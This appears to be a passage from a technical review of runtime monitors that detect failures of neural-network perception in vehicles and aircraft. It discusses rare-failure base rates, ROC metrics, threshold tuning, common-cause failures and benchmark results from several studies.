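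ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft that the standards organisation ASTM published in 2017, is more specific. Compliance with such standards is voluntary unless a regulator or a contract requires it. In He and Schumann's description, the network's output always counts as unassured, even if its inputs are reliable. A conventional program, which the developer certifies separately, monitors the network and operates a switch to an assured fallback. The F3269 design does not provide for a second neural network, so He and Schumann present theirs as an extension.

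ISO/PAS 8800 addresses the safety of AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, a type of ISO document that is also voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance documents for medical devices that contain recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the binding requirements of the underlying laws and regulations in another way.

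Networks that learn in service fit least well into this framework. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), from an industry group with members in aviation, rail and road transport, covers only networks that finish learning before they enter service. It calls this restriction "reasonable and pragmatic". The rover's network, which retrains while the fallback drives, would fall outside that analysis, although the proof of the rover's safety does not depend on the network's weights.

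## How well monitors detect failures

A fallback can respond only to failures that the monitor detects, and people soon ignore a monitor whose alarms are mostly false. A monitor that detects most failures and raises few false alarms in a test can still be unusable in service, where failures are much rarer and most of its alarms may therefore be false.

### When failures are rare

Suppose the centreline network fails on one frame in 10,000, and a monitor detects 95% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%. A million frames then contain 100 failures. The monitor raises an alarm on 95 of them and on 49,995 of the 999,900 acceptable frames, so only 0.2% of its alarms are real. At 20 frames a second, it raises about one false alarm every second.

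If a share p of the frames are failures, D is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

In a test set with equal numbers of failures and acceptable frames, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. With one failure in 10,000 frames, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for even half the alarms to be real.

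Requiring several alarms in a row reduces the false alarms. The table counts each unbroken run of alarms as one.

| Alarms required in a row | Added delay | Chance that a lasting failure triggers them at once | Time between false alarms, independent frames | Time between false alarms, correlated frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 95% | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| 2 | 0.05 s | 90% | 21 s | 6 s |
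| 3 | 0.10 s | 86% | 7 min | 8 s |
| 5 | 0.20 s | 77% | 47 h | 12 s |

If errors in successive frames are independent, requiring five alarms in a row almost eliminates false alarms. It also delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots moves 2.6 m. In the last column, the overall false alarm rate is still 5%, but a false alarm in one frame has an 80% chance of being followed by another in the next. Requiring five alarms then only increases the interval between false alarms from 5 to 12 seconds, because the extra frames add little evidence.

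Because consecutive frames are correlated, a monitor that misses a failure in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A failure that lasts for two frames can never trigger a rule that requires three. Developers should measure false alarms per hour on complete recorded journeys, since a rate per frame doesn't show how the alarms cluster.

### What the common measures hide

Most comparisons of monitors use the area under the ROC curve or the false alarm rate at 95% detection. Two monitors can have the same area but perform differently. For example, monitor A might detect 60% of failures without any false alarms but do no better than chance on the rest, while monitor B's detection rate might rise in proportion to its false alarm rate and reach 100% when the false alarm rate is 40%.

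| Measure | Monitor A | Monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area under the curve | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 60% | 2.5% |
| False alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |

Monitors A and B have the same area under the ROC curve, and B has the lower false alarm rate at 95% detection. But if failures are rare, only A is useful, because B detects almost none of them at a tolerable false alarm rate.

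FPR95 can also mean two things. Some researchers fix the detection rate at 95% and report the false alarm rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary data. This fixes the false alarm rate at 5%, so the error left to report is the share of novel inputs the monitor misses. At that threshold, A misses 38% and B misses 87.5%, which reverses the ranking.

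Neither measure tests whether a developer can choose a good threshold in advance. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* that a large area suggests a good threshold exists but does not ensure that it is easy to find.

### Detecting novel inputs or detecting errors

Many studies score a monitor by how well it separates novel inputs from familiar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested whether this score shows how well the monitor detects the network's errors. They combined each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unusual images: three with unfamiliar objects, three with changed brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with deliberate attacks. They used two networks for each collection, which gave 54 test scenarios.

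One study simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels to reject every unusual image and accept every familiar one. Even for unfamiliar objects, where the network's answer is always wrong, the median share of errors detected was below 93%, because the detector missed the errors the network made on familiar images. For changed images and attacks, the detection rate was lower still, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

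The 93% depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 8% of familiar images wrong, and a test combines 10,000 familiar images with 10,000 novel ones. The perfect detector finds 10,000 of the 10,800 errors, or 93%. If only 10 of 10,000 images in service are novel, it finds 10 of about 809 errors, or 1.2%.

It is also unclear how much an input must change before it counts as novel. When Guérin and colleagues brightened images in steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. A monitor that rejects all images from the first step as novel discards about four correct answers for every error.

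Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors and found that their ranking depended on how they were scored. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues detected the largest share of errors but did not lead in detecting novel inputs. Guérin and colleagues concluded that researchers should score monitors by the errors they detect, because monitors are meant to prevent errors and labelled test data make errors easy to count. They also found that building the boxes only from correctly classified training images raised the average detection rate from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were correct.

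The argument by Guérin and colleagues is convincing for a monitor that has to stop wrong answers, but a novelty score can still show whether the error rate measured in tests applies to the current input. Their detection rates are probably optimistic because, for each monitor that needed a threshold, they chose the threshold that worked best on the test data.

### Whether rankings hold across datasets

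*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that tunes and compares 19 published monitors. One comparison applied all the monitors with an adjustable threshold to the same network for handwritten digits. The table gives the area under the curve for three of them. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, another uses the Mahalanobis distance, and the third uses the softmax confidence.

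| Unusual images | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits with added noise | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Digits with increased contrast | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Rotated digits | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Japanese characters | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise and among the worst on inverted colours. Its area of 0.00 on inverted colours means it scored practically every inverted digit as more familiar than the normal ones. The Mahalanobis distance never fell below 0.62, so some monitors are safer than others when the kind of change is unknown. The results come from a single small network, and Azeem and colleagues warn that the Mahalanobis values can change with the type of processor.

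By 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues had tested 24 methods on more realistic images, using 14 medical datasets grouped into benchmarks for tissue samples, keyhole surgery and brain scans. They found that results from everyday photographs did not hold for these images, so a hospital that chose the leading method for photographs would probably not get the best monitor available. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) improved the Mahalanobis distance, and the new version performed consistently across many networks, but all of them had learned from the same collection of photographs. In *ReAP* (2026), which of the two robot monitors performed better also depended on the robot model. A ranking is therefore most useful for networks and data similar to those in the test.

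The 2025 surveys do not establish which monitor is best. Schotschneider and colleagues did not run a common test of the monitors. Ferreira and colleagues report conflicting experimental results in the literature, and in their earlier benchmark, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers.

Ferreira and colleagues also want researchers to test the complete system, because some errors matter far more than others. Missing a pedestrian can be fatal, whereas mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how the car drives. They cite a study in which simulated drives exposed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

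Tests of complete systems are often small. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor for a simulated car whose perception network failed to meet its safety requirement in 31 of 100 runs. The monitor detected 29 of these failures, and the paper reports no false alarms during normal operation. With so few failures, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 79% to 98%. Even if 100 safe runs produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3% per run.

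### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues measured the trade-off directly in their 2026 runway experiment, which combines a check on the aircraft's position, an input monitor and an activation monitor. They express every result as a share of all images. Safety gain is the share where the network was wrong and the monitor rejected its answer. Residual hazard is the share where the network was wrong but the monitor accepted its answer. Availability cost is the share where the network was right but the monitor rejected its answer. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses the same framework for driving.

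The last column of the table follows from the others and gives the error rate on the images that the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activation | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
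| Position and activation | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected 48% of the network's wrong answers but also 39% of its correct ones. Among the images they accepted, the network was wrong on 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor. Adding the input monitor to the other two rejected another 13% of all images without lowering the error rate on the rest.

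The monitors' combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, so Dario and colleagues consider them complementary. This is weak evidence, because monitors that rejected images at random would produce nearly the same pattern. The input monitor is more useful on damaged images, which it is designed to find. The error rate is high partly because the test was strict, requiring the predicted and true outlines of the runway to overlap by at least 70%. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for a safety-critical system.

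### Thresholds set without real failure data

A developer has to set the threshold before knowing what failures will occur in service. Dang and colleagues measured how much this matters by tuning 24 monitors and testing each against nine threats, again unfamiliar objects, changed images and attacks. They set some thresholds using ordinary data alone, and others using ordinary data plus examples of the tested threat, the other eight threats, or all nine.

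The monitors performed best when the tuning data included only ordinary images and the threat in the test. This is the least realistic case, since a developer who had such examples could add them to the network's training data. Tuning on examples of other threats worked less well and could make the threshold worse, because those examples spread the scores too widely. Published results may therefore overstate performance if researchers tuned and tested on the same kind of threat.

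The measure used for tuning also matters. A common choice is F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold with the best F1 rejected every image in the test. This can happen when errors dominate the tuning data. If 90% of the images are errors, a monitor that rejects everything has an F1 of 0.95, while one with a detection rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.92.

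The geometric mean avoids this problem:

g = √(detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)).

The measure is 0 for the monitor that rejects everything and 0.90 for the other. When the threat is unknown, Dang and colleagues recommend using this measure to tune the monitor on ordinary data alone, with the network's mistakes on ordinary images serving as the failures.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that developers cannot measure a novelty detector's absolute detection rate, because no dataset represents everything that might lie outside its intended use. They can, however, measure how often it rejects ordinary data.

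The best response is to make narrower claims. A developer can set the threshold to limit false alarms on ordinary data and report detection rates only for named threats. The 2022 paper gives the example of a component approved only for use in Germany. If half of all out-of-scope uses occur abroad, and a location check detects 99% of those, the check alone detects 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses. Both inputs are assumptions, but other engineers can examine and challenge them.

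### Failures that the monitor shares with the network

Suppose a network fails once in 10,000 frames and its monitor misses 5% of failures. If the misses are independent of the kind of failure, one frame in 200,000 contains an undetected failure. Now suppose that a fifth of the failures are common-cause failures, in which the cause of the failure, such as glare in a shared camera, also disables the monitor. If the monitor still misses 5% of the other failures, it misses 24% of all failures, and undetected failures are nearly five times as common, at one frame in 42,000.

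The damaged runway images show when this happens. The table gives the share of the network's errors that each monitor detected.

| Images | Network's error rate | Detected by activation monitor | Detected by input monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Slight noise | 32% | 12% | 100% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 6% | 100% |
| Very high brightness | 61% | 34% | 100% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 16% |

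As the noise increased, the network made more errors and the activation monitor detected a smaller share of them. At high brightness the monitor detected a larger share, so monitoring a network's activations does not always lead to common-cause failure. The input monitor does not depend on the network, but its 100% detection rates came from rejecting practically every image, including those the network got right. It also missed most errors under moderate frosted blur, where the two monitors together detected only 29% of errors.

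Dario and colleagues suggest filtering out damaged images first and using the activation monitor on the rest. This works for noise, but a stronger safeguard is a second source of information that the same fault cannot affect. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that compares a camera network's output with distances from a laser scanner. This check suits tasks involving shape or position, but a laser scanner cannot distinguish a 30 speed-limit sign from an 80 one.

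In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a verified safety layer may use a neural network's output to monitor another function only if a fault in that function cannot affect the output. The safety proof depends on this independence. For example, the safety layer can use lane detection to determine whether an obstacle is in the vehicle's own lane. The paper treats lane and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But both use the same sensor data, so glare could disable both at once. A designer who relies on the proof therefore also needs to rule out shared sensor faults.

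### Tests on artificially changed images

Researchers often create test failures by adding noise, blur or brightness to ordinary images. This is easy, and the original labels usually still apply because the scene has not changed. But a monitor that detects added noise may not detect worn paint or an unfamiliar runway layout. Extreme changes can also make the label meaningless, as Guérin and colleagues show with a picture so bright that it is unclear whether it still shows a dog.

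In the runway experiment, even the undamaged images were computer-generated. The dataset also includes real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because they had trained the network only on computer-generated images. Their results therefore do not show how the monitors would perform with a real camera.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues argue that artificial tests are justified because a monitor has a simpler task than the network. The monitor gives only a yes or no, so a developer can check whether it rejects altered data without testing the network on every plausible input. This argument is good when the test imitates a known fault, such as a noisy sensor, but weaker for unforeseen conditions. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues themselves note that researchers do not yet fully understand where these methods work.

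A better approach is to collect data in which conditions changed naturally. The medical benchmarks of Gutbrod and colleagues include images from different scanners and frames in which smoke from surgery fills the view. The surgical network was trained only on frames without smoke, so the smoky frames test its monitor on a real change in conditions. Such data still cover only changes that someone has already recorded.

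### Evidence from systems in service

The image-monitor comparisons above use recorded, altered or simulated data and don't measure performance on vehicles or aircraft in everyday service. Such tests can show that a monitor has a weakness, but not how often it will fail in use. The evidence from service is better for language models. For example, Anthropic tested Claude Code's monitor on real actions, though it chose the cases and published the results itself.

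Part of the difficulty is that a vehicle usually has no record of the correct answer. Ferreira and colleagues explain that operators must therefore store the sensor data and label them later. Checking only the alarms would reveal the false ones but none of the missed failures. In the example with one failure in 10,000 frames and a detection rate of 95%, about one in 190,000 frames without an alarm contains a missed failure, so someone would have to label about 1.9 million such frames to find ten missed failures.

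In cars with a human driver, each takeover by the driver marks a possible failure, so nobody has to label every frame. Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor that used the sequences preceding earlier takeovers to learn to predict when a driver would have to take over. But drivers also take over for other reasons, and takeover data omit failures that the driver did not notice.
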